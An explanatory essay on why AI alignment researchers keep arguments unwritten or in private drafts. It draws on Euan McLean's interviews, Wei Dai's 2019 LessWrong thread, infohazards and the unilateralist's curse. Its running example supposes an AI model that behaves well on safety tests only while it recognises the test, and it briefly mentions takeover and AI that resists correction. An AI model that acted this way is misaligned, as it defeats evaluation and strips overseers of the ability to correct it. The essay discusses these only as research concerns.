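# Why alignment researchers leave arguments unwritten or share them only as private drafts

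## What goes unwritten, and how the explanations can be told apart

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to pursue aims and behave in ways that fit human values, even in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. It is the core of AI safety, a wider field that also covers company procedures and regulation. Alignment researchers depend heavily on argument. They cannot let a dangerous system fail as an experiment, so they work from sparse and indirect evidence, as Navaie explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

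Much of alignment researchers' reasoning has stayed out of public view. They repeat it over lunch, try it out at retreats and share it in documents that only invited people can open. Some of it is published years later, and some never is. Researchers give different reasons for this, and the right remedy depends on which reason is correct. For example, a transcriber would help a researcher who is short of time, but not one whose employer forbids publication.

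### Three states of an argument

Suppose a researcher believes that a good score on a safety test is weak evidence that an advanced AI model is safe, because a model that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it ends. At first she only explains this to colleagues at lunch. It is then an unwritten argument, meaning one that its holder uses and repeats in conversation but has not written down. Her colleagues can question her on the spot, but people elsewhere cannot look the argument up, and if two colleagues later remember it differently, they have no text to check.

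Next she types four pages into an online document and sends the link to eight people. The argument is now a private draft, which only people the author chooses can read and comment on. The eight can object to particular sentences, and she can fix the reasoning before anyone else sees it. A ninth researcher, who is designing this sort of test, does not know the document exists.

Finally she posts the text on a public site. It counts as published here even if no journal has reviewed it, because strangers can cite it, attack it or build on it, though they may not. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. Only one person did the coding, and with so small a sample the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, but the result is a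 reason not to assume that publication leads to outside testing.

The boundaries between the states are not sharp. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) treats release as a set of choices about what to share and with whom, and points out that researchers already choose different audiences for different work. The lunchtime researcher might publish her conclusion while the three objections that nearly changed her mind stay in the draft.

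### Where researchers talk and publish

Researchers talk in the offices of AI companies and research groups, in shared workspaces, and at workshops and retreats. Private drafts are mostly Google Docs, where readers can comment on particular lines. A 2019 LessWrong thread, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, is about this practice.

LessWrong is a public discussion site with a strong focus on alignment, rationality and philosophy. In 2018, its team launched the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research alone. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong. Anyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the text, or can submit it to a queue. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least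 one sentence of explanation if they refuse. In the thread *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a person who had approved applications said that people usually became members through comments that members had promoted, alignment work the approver already knew and thought good, or attendance at certain in-person events.

Another public outlet is the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its readers care about risks from AI. Researchers also publish preprints, which are academic papers they post on a public server without waiting for peer review.

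Readers on the forums vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Users have karma too, and those with more of it can cast stronger votes. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out for LessWrong, a strong vote adds or removes 1 point if the voter has no karma, 6 points if the voter has 1,000, and 16 if the voter has 500,000. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score. An author who posts an argument therefore gets a visible score, which a private draft doesn't have, and a few established readers can change it substantially.

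### What seventeen interviews found

The best single piece of evidence that much goes unwritten is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), by Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He started from the premise that many ideas and opinions about AI risk exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Between March 2023 and February 2024 he held 17 semi-structured interviews, using a standard list of questions but letting the wording and the conversation vary. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research was most promising, and what mistakes the field had made. He also asked people to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others.

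He had expected more agreement than he found. The counts below are his.

| View | Interviewees for | Interviewees against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's large language models, with some changes | 7 | 4 |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI is a believable route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important part of preventing disaster | 7 | 2 |
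| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The rows do not add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview, and McLean warns against treating silence as disagreement. Still, he concludes that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider would infer.

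This only partly supports the premise. McLean did not check the answers against what each person had already published, and some of them were already in print. Richard Ngo had a post on how AI copes with longer and longer tasks, and Nora Belrose referred McLean to her own post against pausing. The literature lacked the overall pattern of opinion and the views of people who had not got round to writing. McLean also reports that he often had to push people before they would say anything concrete, which suggests that some of what researchers leave unwritten is closer to a hunch than to an argument they could simply type up.

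One reader of the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, complained that the sample leaned towards technical researchers at the leading AI companies and people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Another replied that McLean had said the sample might not be representative. Such a skew would make any estimate of how common a view is less reliable, but it matters much less for the finding that experts disagree in ways that are hard to see from outside, since people in a wider sample would probably have disagreed more.

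### Six explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is a shortage of time, since writing takes hours that a busy researcher could spend on research. If this is the main constraint, researchers should share more arguments when they can use formats that take less of their time, such as a recorded conversation, a written dialogue, or distillation, where someone else turns rough notes or talk into a text that people who were not there can follow. The subject of the argument should make little difference. However, *Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, saying that he usually declined to correspond with one person because it took as much time and energy as addressing thousands. On that reasoning, a shortage of time should push people who write at all towards writing in public. It can explain why an argument stays unwritten, but it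 doesn't easily explain why a researcher who has already written four careful pages sends them to only eight people.

High standards for finished text are a separate cause. If they are keeping work private, we should find many nearly complete drafts, and authors should be willing to release short or openly rough pieces while holding back ambitious ones. The Alignment Forum's FAQ offers the rule of thumb that a thought worth raising with a colleague or at a research workshop is welcome. In a survey of 34 early users, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1 out of 5, close to the 4.4 for new theoretical research. But the FAQ also says that the site has higher standards than LessWrong and vets submissions heavily, so a cautious author could read it as either encouraging or discouraging rough work. Authors who keep drafts private despite the workshop rule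 are probably applying their own standards, or the standards they think readers hold.

If fear of public criticism keeps a researcher from posting, we should expect her silence to depend on the audience. She should speak freely among people she trusts and go quiet in front of strangers, even when the text is finished. Publishing under a pseudonym, or somewhere without votes and comments, should help. A recording should not help much if it includes her name and her mistakes, even if it saves her ten hours.

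Preference for private feedback is easy to confuse with fear, because both lead authors to share a draft with only a few people. An author with this preference thinks that chosen readers will give her better comments sooner. An administrator of the Alignment Forum, answering a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, recalled that almost all the researchers consulted before its launch said they would not take part in an open forum. He attributed this to the low quality of open forums. If this preference is the main cause, we should expect authors to lose interest once they have their comments, leaving well-discussed drafts unreleased. We should also expect researchers without a network of willing readers to publish earlier and more often, since the public is their only source of feedback.

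Another possible explanation is that researchers lack permission to write. McLean notes that staff at the leading AI companies face contractual limits on what they can say about an employer or former employer, in some cases for life. If this explanation is right, company researchers should write more after leaving, if their contracts let them, and people at universities should write freely on subjects that company staff avoid. Offering company researchers an easier format should make no difference.

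### Infohazards and the unilateralist's curse

The remaining explanation is that the argument itself could do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard, now usually shortened to infohazard, as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He noted that specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and that a general idea can be too, because a capable developer may work out the details. Even repeating published information can add risk by drawing attention to it. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

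The usual worry in alignment is capabilities spillover, in which someone uses an idea from safety research to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. For example, an explanation of why a training method fails may also show how to make it work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, and urged researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Many of McLean's interviewees resisted this way of thinking, answering that any useful safety research might speed up AI somewhat and that doing none was hardly an option.

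A further argument for caution concerns who gets to decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which each member can release something alone, and all of them want only the common good. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the value of release. The most optimistic member then decides for everyone, so release happens more often than the group's judgment warrants. This is the unilateralist's curse. If the true value of release is V, a negative number, and F is the cumulative distribution of the members' independent errors, the chance that at least one of N members wrongly releases is

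P = 1 − F(−V)^N

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and V = −1, one person makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. To correct for this, each person can require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the best rule for two people is to release only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people only if it exceeds 1.

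Each reader invited to see a private draft adds another person who could release the idea. The model probably overstates this danger for a close circle, because people who have argued over the same draft do not make independent errors. Bostrom and colleagues also show the reverse of the curse, in which a group acts too rarely because any one member can block an action. A company that needs four managers to approve a post is in that position.

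If infohazards are the main cause, researchers should stay silent mostly on sensitive subjects. The same researcher should write readily about forecasting or research methods but withhold ideas that might improve AI systems, whatever the format and however friendly the audience. She should also be somewhat more willing to share an idea once others have published it independently. However, outsiders cannot inspect what she withheld. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, argued that secrecy instead suggests weak work, because hidden results have had little outside criticism and people with impressive results would be tempted to share them. That does not follow for someone who sincerely fears the consequences and resists the temptation, but outsiders cannot rule out that the work is weak just because a researcher says it is dangerous. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for judging such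 claims, which would at least take the decision away from the author.

### The trouble with asking people

Nearly any of these causes could explain a single private document. They are easier to tell apart when one thing changes and the rest stays the same, as when a researcher leaves a company but keeps the same interests, or talks for two hours on a recording about a subject she had never found time to write up.

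Such cases are scarce, and most of the evidence is self-report from people who chose to answer in public, which biases it. People who dread public criticism are unlikely to say so in a public thread, those under strict contracts may not be free to mention them, and those who think an idea is dangerous may avoid even hinting at its subject. Lack of time is easy to admit, so it is probably overrepresented among the stated reasons. McLean's interviews have a similar gap. He approached staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had decided in 2018 to keep its research internal by default, but none was available. His 17 interviewees therefore include critics of MIRI's secrecy but nobody from MIRI to defend it.

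## Why researchers comment on private documents: the 2019 discussion

On 12 January 2019 Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, asked its users why people who work on AI safety talk so much more in private drafts than in public. His thread, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, received seven answers from six people. They mostly described their own habits or guessed at other people's, so the thread is more useful for identifying motives than for ranking them.

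### What Dai noticed

When authors invited Dai to comment on drafts about AI safety, he found that the drafts quickly drew comments, often around ten times as many as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some came from people who almost never wrote on the Forum or LessWrong. Some comments only pointed out typos, but he thought there was also a lot of substantial discussion.

Alignment posts from that week mostly have between 1 and 23 comments on LessWrong, so ten times as many could mean a hundred or more. Dai gave no count, and he was judging only from documents he had access to. If people tended to send him their more ambitious drafts, or if he remembered the busy ones better, the usual gap was smaller than tenfold. But nobody in the thread disputed the pattern, and Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, replied that the team had already thought about it a lot.

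Dai was bothered that many of the comments never reached the published text. An author might leave out an objection because they disagreed with it or wanted to save space, and the public would never see it. Dai preferred to comment in public so that his effort wasn't wasted, and had trouble understanding people who preferred to comment privately.

In an earlier comment on the EA Forum, Dai had explained how unwritten criticism can mislead outsiders. The discussion compared MIRI's theoretical work on how to design reliable agents with Paul Christiano's approach, in which AI systems would learn to reason from humans. Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because it had received less scrutiny. He estimated that MIRI's work had attracted at least ten times as much online discussion. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas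 without writing down their criticisms. An outsider would therefore find many published objections to MIRI's approach and few to Christiano's, and couldn't tell whether Christiano's had fewer problems or its critics just hadn't written them down.

### From first readers to publication

Raemon's answer describes how a draft develops. The researcher with four pages on safety tests, for example, would first show the document to one or two people to check that it makes sense at all. Raemon gave this advice about plans, which he said people can develop the same way as essays. He thought an author could be a lot more confident in a plan that had survived four readers with different perspectives.

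One reader selects her claim that a model will behave well until the test ends, and asks how the model would know the test had ended. His comment appears next to the claim, so he doesn't have to summarise the argument before objecting to it. Raemon suspected that giving each comment a location also helps people keep track of a long discussion, much as some people memorise a list by imagining its items in different rooms.

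In a private document, a reader can suggest a replacement for a sentence, which the author can accept and other readers can comment on. After a few days of this, the author has a second draft without having sat down to write one. On a blog, she would have to set aside time to turn the comments into a new version, then wait to hear whether it answered them. Raemon added that a public post feels final, which makes it a bit odd to post a second draft.

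She can then send the document to more people, either all at once or one group at a time. People who design safety tests might look for practical mistakes first, and then a few sceptics could attack the premise that a model would behave strategically. Sending it in groups lets her fix the most obvious errors before the later groups read it.

Drafts can also let people check how an author has represented them. In *People are right/just to fear you developing political language*, the writer planned to summarise an eight-hour conversation in a Google Doc and let all the participants comment before publishing it. The writer thought a good distillation of a conversation should be one that all parties accept as representing them well. Checking was especially useful here because the conversation had left little written record.

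In Raemon's account, the author eventually notices that the draft is finished and that publishing it would take little more effort. But not all drafts get published. Dai knew of a couple of important ones that were still unpublished, and Elo, another participant, admitted to having unpublished drafts in Google Docs. High standards or a preference for private feedback could explain this, but neither Dai nor Elo said which it was.

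### Why readers comment more freely

Several answers were about the risks of commenting publicly. ESRogs guessed that people don't want to go on record with an off-the-cuff thought, especially if they represent an organisation. Raemon agreed, and added that some people are discussing infohazards or partly secret information. But he thought that for many documents, literal secrecy mattered less than a general sense of safety and trust, because people can worry less about being wrong in private.

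He described what can happen when someone makes a careless remark in public. A critic may attack it because they missed the point, or just to lower the speaker's status. The speaker can then spend a long time defending something that was never the main idea, or stay silent and seem to be ignoring the critic. Onlookers without the background may find the criticism reasonable, even if the speaker has already answered it ten times elsewhere and has no patience to answer it again.

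Lukas_Gloor said that comments took him three to five times longer to write when he polished them, so he often lost the motivation to comment at all. Among people who knew him well, he could write that AIs might carry out some complicated sequence of actions, and nobody would think he was confidently predicting it. In public, he would feel a strong urge to add qualifications, which he found tedious.

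If Gloor's figures are typical, a comment that takes ten minutes in a private document would take 30 to 50 minutes in public. A reader with a free hour could leave six private comments, or one or two public ones. That would explain much of a tenfold gap, and abandoned comments would explain more. Shortage of time and fear of criticism are also hard to separate, because he spends the extra time protecting himself from misreadings.

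Another participant pointed out that access is by invitation, so readers feel that the author has specifically asked them to take part, whereas a public post is addressed to no one in particular. This could explain why people who never post on a forum still comment on drafts, even if they aren't afraid of commenting publicly.

Elo thought the main difference was tone. In a Google Doc, both author and commenter see a comment as an attempt to help, whereas commenters on LessWrong often set out to show that the author is wrong. Someone replied that this sounded like a bug in LessWrong. Habryka, also of the LessWrong team, thought it was partly a bug that the team could fix and partly a fact about public communication. He and Raemon had in mind a scale of conversational styles, which Raemon took from a recent post by Abram Demski, an alignment researcher. The scale runs from open verbal combat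 up through intellectual debate and mutual curiosity to "exchanging gears", where people compare the detailed workings of their views.

Habryka argued that more collaborative styles need more trust, and that a conversation usually settles near the level that the pair of participants with the least trust can support. The number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, so it grows much faster than the group. An author and eight readers make 36 pairs, and she may know the readers well enough to expect goodwill throughout the group. A hundred people make 4,950 pairs, and it would be surprising if none of those were hostile. On this view, a large audience makes discussion more guarded even if nearly everyone in it is friendly.

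Commenters disagreed somewhat about votes. Dr. Jamchie guessed that people speak more freely in Google Docs because they have no karma to lose there. Another commenter had received negative karma for a comment that missed the point of an unclear post, and expected this to happen much more with drafts, where the ideas are still forming. Habryka thought karma helped, because it gives more weight to members whom others trust without completely shutting out newcomers. Both views could be right, since weighted votes can improve a discussion for readers while making new participants more nervous about joining.

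### Whether the software matters

Google Docs differs from a forum in its features and its audience, so Dai's comparison can't show which of them makes people comment. ESRogs and Raemon thought the software mattered. But Thrasymachus, who prefers to share drafts privately, noted that the practice is older than Google Docs, and thought the key feature of the practice was the author's control over who sees the text.

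People outside alignment had similar habits. In June 2019 Lifehacker recommended writing a blog post in an online document and sharing it with selected friends. The inventor Star Simpson called this "lazy blogging", and the investor Kevin Kwok called it "private memos". Simpson liked being able to see who had opened the document, edit or delete it, and skip organizing her ideas. Infohazards are therefore probably not the main reason for the format, though they could still explain why particular alignment drafts stay private.

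A better test would keep the software and change the audience. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, did roughly this in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. After discussing the proposal with Ball in a Google Doc, he published the link and invited his blog's readers to comment. He asked them to be nice to everyone in the document and said he would otherwise have to shut the experiment down, so he evidently didn't expect the margin-comment format to ensure politeness. One open document isn't conclusive, but his worry fits Habryka's explanation better than one based on software.

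### The case for refining work in private

Thrasymachus gave the fullest defence of private drafts. His first reason was that he usually knows who is likely to improve his work, so showing it to everyone would almost certainly lower the average quality of the feedback.

That is probably true on average, but an author looking for a fatal mistake needs only one reader who can find it, and that reader may be someone she has never heard of. *Why I prefer public conversations* recommends public forums for any discussion that isn't sensitive, largely because strangers with similar interests can find it through search engines. When Felicifia, a forum where the essay's author discussed philosophy, asked people how they had found it, more than half of those who answered said through Google. An author who posts her argument publicly might find a critic the same way, though she would also have to read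 many less useful comments.

His second reason was about relationships. When he sends someone a draft, he implicitly promises to take their criticism seriously, which makes it more worthwhile for them to comment carefully. The exchange may also strengthen a working relationship. He doesn't owe a reply to every critic of a public post, and an author can't promise careful attention to an unlimited number of people.

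His third reason was that he could make mistakes in private. If a draft contained an embarrassing error, or a sentence that someone could read as objectionable, he wanted a friend to catch it before it became part of the permanent public record. He noted that people inside and outside the community had published harsh criticism of off-the-cuff remarks and inferred serious faults in the speaker from them. Elo similarly thought that it is much safer for an author to be wrong in a draft than in print.

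Thrasymachus also thought that sharing drafts privately before publishing was good for the field. He described a division of labour in which a small group refines early work while the stakes are low, and the author then publishes it, risking his reputation on it being worth reading. Readers who don't want to check every step get a text with fewer mistakes. Critics get a stronger argument to attack, and he was happy for debate to be fairly adversarial after publication. He accepted that a chosen circle could become an echo chamber and miss an important objection, and he expected public disagreement to help when that happened.

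But this relies on able critics responding after publication. Dai observed that some people who commented on drafts almost never took part in public forums. A reader who has already explained her objection to the author may see little point in explaining it again to strangers. The objection may then never appear in public, and the published text will seem less controversial than it was among the people who read the draft. Navaie's pilot study gives little reason to assume that other critics raise the missing objections.

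Thrasymachus thought the biggest problem was that some people who could contribute had no way into these networks, and several participants took up this point. He was less worried about lost comments. He said that people could adapt their private comments and post them publicly, and could stop giving feedback to authors who repeatedly neglected it.

### What happens to the comments

One participant answered that people don't repost their private comments, and that asking them to do it from time to time wouldn't change their incentives. The participant gave no figures, but the claim matches what Dai had seen, and Thrasymachus admitted that rewriting a comment takes more effort than posting it publicly in the first place.

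In the example of the safety-test draft, a reader asked how a model would know when a test ends, and the author changed the paragraph without fully answering him. Repeating the objection in public would take extra effort, because the reader would have to explain what the draft originally claimed and why the new version is still wrong, then polish his explanation for strangers. It would be easier to let the matter drop, especially since he may feel uncomfortable publicly criticising someone who trusted him with an early draft.

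A lost comment matters most when it is an objection that the author considered and rejected, because a reader may judge it differently. Nobody needs a record of corrected typos, and readers benefit from accepted objections through the improved text. Thrasymachus's suggestion of withdrawing from authors who neglect feedback might teach an author to pay more attention, but the public still wouldn't see the objections she rejected.

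Even when an author wants to preserve the discussion, it is hard to fit into an essay because comments follow the order in which people thought of things, not the order of the argument. Someone has to work out which exchanges reached a conclusion and add them to the text, which is much more work than deleting resolved comments.

Raemon agreed with Dai that hidden comments waste a lot of potential, although he sympathised with people who wanted privacy while they worked out their ideas. He wanted Google Docs to have a button that would publish a finished document together with all its comments. But people comment freely partly because they aren't on the record. If they knew that the author could publish everything later, they might start to qualify and polish their comments on the first draft. The author could ask each of them for permission afterwards, but that would bring back some of the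 work the button was meant to save.

An author can still publish a document together with its comments. After a long debate in which he had mostly questioned Yudkowsky's beliefs, Ngo set out his own in a Google Doc. The public version, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, includes the inline comments and uses different colours for the chat, the document and the comments, so readers can follow the objections as well as the essay. This is close to what Dai wanted, but such posts seem to be rare.

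### LessWrong's own shared drafts

When Dai wrote his question, LessWrong already let authors share drafts, and he asked whether anyone used the feature. Raemon replied that the team was looking into making posts more like Google Docs, so that people and organisations could write internal documents on the site and later publish them more easily. He said this was a lot of work and that the team couldn't promise it in the immediate future.

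The team released a test version in early 2022, about 18 months after starting work. It let several people edit a draft together, comment on particular lines and suggest changes. The team saw four problems with the usual practice of writing in Google Docs and copying the result to LessWrong. Authors had to reformat the text, they had to treat feedback and publication as completely separate steps, Google Docs didn't support the standard notation for mathematics, and valuable comments never reached the public. The new editor dealt with the first three. Comments on a draft were still visible only in editing mode, to people with permission, and the team said it would look into ways of publishing them.

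Some authors were enthusiastic, particularly about the mathematics. One said he still needed Google Docs because some of his readers didn't use LessWrong and disliked creating accounts. LessWrong has since added the option to share a draft with anyone who has the link. Its editor guide warns that comments and suggestions can disappear if an author turns off link access without having shared the draft with anyone by name, though turning sharing back on may recover them.

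Users have also asked for line-by-line comments on published posts. In *Suggestion*, someone who had just received fast, detailed feedback on a LessWrong draft wanted the same feature after publication so that a post could keep improving. A member of the LessWrong team wrote in *Private notes on LW* about possibly building a way to read a post with another person's annotations. Either feature could bring the convenience of a shared document to public discussion, but would not make earlier private comments public.

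The team replaced the editor again in early 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, posts now save automatically in real time, as in Google Docs, and authors can let an AI system comment on a draft and suggest edits, which gives them a first round of criticism without asking a colleague. But none of the announced features publishes a draft's comments with the finished post, the part of the plan that would have addressed Dai's complaint.

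### Private discussion in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Dai's comparison, so it is hard to know whether as much of the discussion still happens in shared documents as it did in 2019. The recent evidence is about the conditions that favour such documents. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described a field in which researchers often work, live and socialise with one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew and could just message. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

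A need for speed explains why researchers avoid conferences, but not why they would avoid forums, where they can post within minutes. Transformer praised LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for detailed, good-faith discussions with a quick turnaround. Elo's 2019 description was less favorable, but Elo was comparing LessWrong with Google Docs, while the Transformer article was comparing the forums with academic venues.

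There are also closed chat groups. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists an invitation-only Slack group as very active. The group is for participants and facilitators of BlueDot Impact's courses, so it may contain more teaching than research. In 2022, LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* mentioned another invitation-only Slack, for people working to improve the alignment research community. They could join by sending an organiser an overview of their involvement. It is unclear from either listing whether members work out new arguments there or mostly exchange news.

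In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in traditional machine learning venues. Some said they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers. Another reason was the most direct statement of a preference for a small audience: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher who believes that also has little reason to post on a forum, since a document shared with her colleagues already reaches everyone she wants to hear from.

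## Who can read and comment on private drafts, and what outsiders miss

An author can't send a draft to people she doesn't know about, even if she would want their comments. The ninth researcher in the safety-test example hadn't heard of the draft, so he couldn't ask to see it, and he couldn't have found it with a search engine.

### How people get in

Authors mostly send drafts to people they already know. Thrasymachus, who defended private drafts in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, described how good public comments can also lead to invitations. If Alice notices that Bob makes good remarks in public, she will be more interested in showing him her next draft, and more likely to agree if he asks her to look at one of his. Once Bob is in a document, the other readers see his comments, and some of them may invite him to read their own drafts.

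Newcomers therefore have to post their early and possibly mistaken thoughts publicly and permanently to earn a place in the private groups where established members can be wrong more safely. Someone who is good at criticising drafts but dreads public argument may never post at all.

Dai said that the dynamic Thrasymachus described made him anxious about commenting in Google Docs even when he was invited, and that he enjoyed it less than commenting in public. He worried that he might not be invited again if he contributed nothing good or wrote something dumb. He would then miss many good arguments and even entire articles, because many drafts come out much later or never. He also felt he had to make a good first impression on people in the documents whom he had never talked to because they didn't take part in public forums.

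Dai added that this fear came from experience. He had gained access to a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only because he found out about them by accident and asked for an invitation. The authors evidently didn't mind including him, so they had probably just not thought to invite him. But many of them would have recognised his name, and they might have refused a stranger. Dai also couldn't say how many drafts he had missed.

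His account complicates the idea that people comment freely in private because they feel safe there. Raemon said it had significantly changed his thinking, though he had talked to only one other person with the same experience. He now suspected that private documents feel safer to authors than to commenters. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said that he had felt this anxiety too, but that it wasn't particularly strong or common. Raemon then realised that he would probably feel it himself in a document beyond his current standing, or among people he didn't know well, especially if he badly wanted to be invited again. His experience among people he knew was very different. Private documents thus seem to be comfortable mostly for people who are already secure in the group.

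Evan R. Murphy suggested that Google Docs could let readers comment anonymously, or show their comments only to the authors. A newcomer then wouldn't have to impress the other readers. But those readers also couldn't learn that he comments well, so he would lose one way of getting further invitations.

### The proposed remedy

Thrasymachus worried most that capable critics and authors might never get into a network of good readers. As a remedy, he wanted members of existing networks to watch for posts and comments by outsiders, who could then build a reputation and be included later.

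One participant replied that people generally don't do this, even though they could. The participant offered no evidence, and the Alignment Forum is a partial exception, since an outsider's comment can count towards membership if a member promotes it. But the remedy only works if established people read the public forums, and some of the people Dai met in drafts almost never took part in them. An EA Forum author has similarly observed that only a small handful of the long-standing members of effective altruism they knew were still active on the Forum. An outsider can therefore write good comments there for a year without reaching the people whose drafts she would like to read.

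Another participant proposed a "draft party", a LessWrong post under which anyone could share a draft. Elo replied that he had already suggested similar ideas, including a separate area of the forum for drafts, and that people had received them poorly. Raemon thought the ideas were generally good but would need several things to go right at once. He said Google Docs works for people who already have a network of reviewers and want to use it. Newcomers can use Google Docs too, but they may have nobody to send a draft to.

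### Governance researchers and technical researchers in 2019

Even experienced people in the field can be outsiders to some of its private discussions. In 2019 Dai asked on LessWrong who was thinking about how countries and companies could coordinate on AI, and where they discussed it. He knew of only one place to look, a centre at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) that studied AI governance, meaning the policies and institutions that might control AI.

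A source said that a fair amount of discussion was not public, both because it often took a while to become a book or paper and because people kept some of it private over concerns about infohazards and the unilateralist's curse. Slow writing mostly delays publication, but those concerns could keep a document private indefinitely, or at least until someone else publishes the same idea.

Dai then got access to some of these documents, a small sample that he thought was at least somewhat representative. All the authors seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical safety would produce safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They also seemed to assume that this safe AGI could compete with systems that other developers build with less care. On these assumptions, the main problem is to prevent a race to the bottom,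 in which some developers get ahead by spending too little on safety.

Technical researchers were discussing a different problem. Some suspected that no feasible amount of investment would make AGI both safe and competitive. If they were right, it wouldn't be enough for every developer to spend properly on safety. At some point countries would have to agree to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI, which is far more demanding. A governance researcher who missed this discussion could write a careful paper on safety standards that addressed the wrong problem.

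A technical researcher with access to the governance drafts could have questioned the assumption in a margin comment, as Dai in effect did when he saw them. Governance researchers were missing information too, because technical researchers had not written down all their doubts. Dai knew at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to think that building safe, competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach wouldn't work. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to such an AI, and as far as he knew, they had never written anything like that in public. Dai noted that he rarely had the chance to speak privately with safety researchers, which makes two such cases more striking.

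Two replies supported Dai's impression of the governance side. One said it fitted people who weren't very involved in technical work, except for Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. Its author also thanked Dai for making the most useful private information public while revealing little else. The other suggested persuading researchers at a few leading organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and asking them to pass the message on.

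Dai doubted that this would work, arguing that most safety researchers didn't see it as their job to produce evidence that the problem was hard, and that governance researchers would probably dismiss a few pessimists as outliers. The person who had made the suggestion had a very different impression, but set the matter aside because the two couldn't settle it without discussing specific people. They disagreed about what researchers privately believed, and both were relying on conversations they couldn't repeat.

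Another commenter, who claimed to be about midway between Dai and the typical governance researcher, thought the two sides might instead disagree about whether the AI likely to arrive in the next 25 years would be impossible to align, how plausible the extreme cooperation Dai wanted was, and how much governance researchers needed to protect their credibility. The commenter gave a 10 percent chance of transformative general AI within 20 years, and a 6 percent chance of getting one that was incorrigible, meaning that it would resist correction by its operators. This implies a 60 percent chance of an incorrigible system if general AI arrives in that time. The commenter was therefore fairly pessimistic about the technical problem, but thought general AI was probably further off and gave extreme cooperation only about a 5 percent chance. A governance researcher with these views might reasonably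 work on modest agreements without believing that alignment is easy. Dai may have mistaken some such choices for technical optimism, although he had read the documents and his claim was about the assumptions in them.

Dai didn't quote from the private documents or name their authors, so his readers had to trust his summary and his judgement that the sample was representative. The supporting replies strengthen his evidence somewhat, but the people who wrote them also seem to have relied on private knowledge.

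One participant who considered the worries about infohazards legitimate still wanted the community to work out quickly how to engage the public and policymakers, because the sensitive ideas were becoming public anyway, on a timescale of years, and explaining them first might be an advantage. Other organisations were already shaping AI policy, and many people who could have helped had never come across serious thinking on the subject. Secrecy can still be useful under this argument, which requires only that its benefits shrink with time while the harm of leaving people out continues.

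Publishing hadn't produced much discussion either. A member of a 2018 panel of prize-winning authors said that the panelists had discussed the papers among themselves, but that most papers on the subject got no response and nobody built on them. The same person was more hopeful after a conference in San Francisco, where perhaps 30 people were discussing coordination on AI, though anyone who hadn't attended would have missed that discussion too. Dai's preferred next step was a private forum where people could talk about such concerns more frankly. This is surprising from someone who so disliked seeing comments wasted in private documents, since the forum would have connected the two groups of researchers but still excluded everyone else.

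### Trusting documents one hasn't read

People who hear about a private discussion they weren't part of have to decide how much to trust its conclusions. Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about this in 2020 under CarlaZoeC's post *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*. Value-alignment here means agreement among people in the movement. She argued that effective altruists prefer to work with people who think like them because it is efficient, but that this makes it harder to notice shared mistakes.

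CarlaZoeC complained that members trusted that secret Google documents circulating among leaders contained the information that justified the movement's priorities. She also thought that trust in leaders let them withhold important information on the grounds that it was an infohazard. Criticism was difficult because members who were puzzled by a leader's decision couldn't easily tell whether they disagreed with it or had failed to understand it. If they spoke up, others might conclude that they just didn't get it. She said that other members had told her they shared her worries but kept quiet in public for fear of losing respect or funding.

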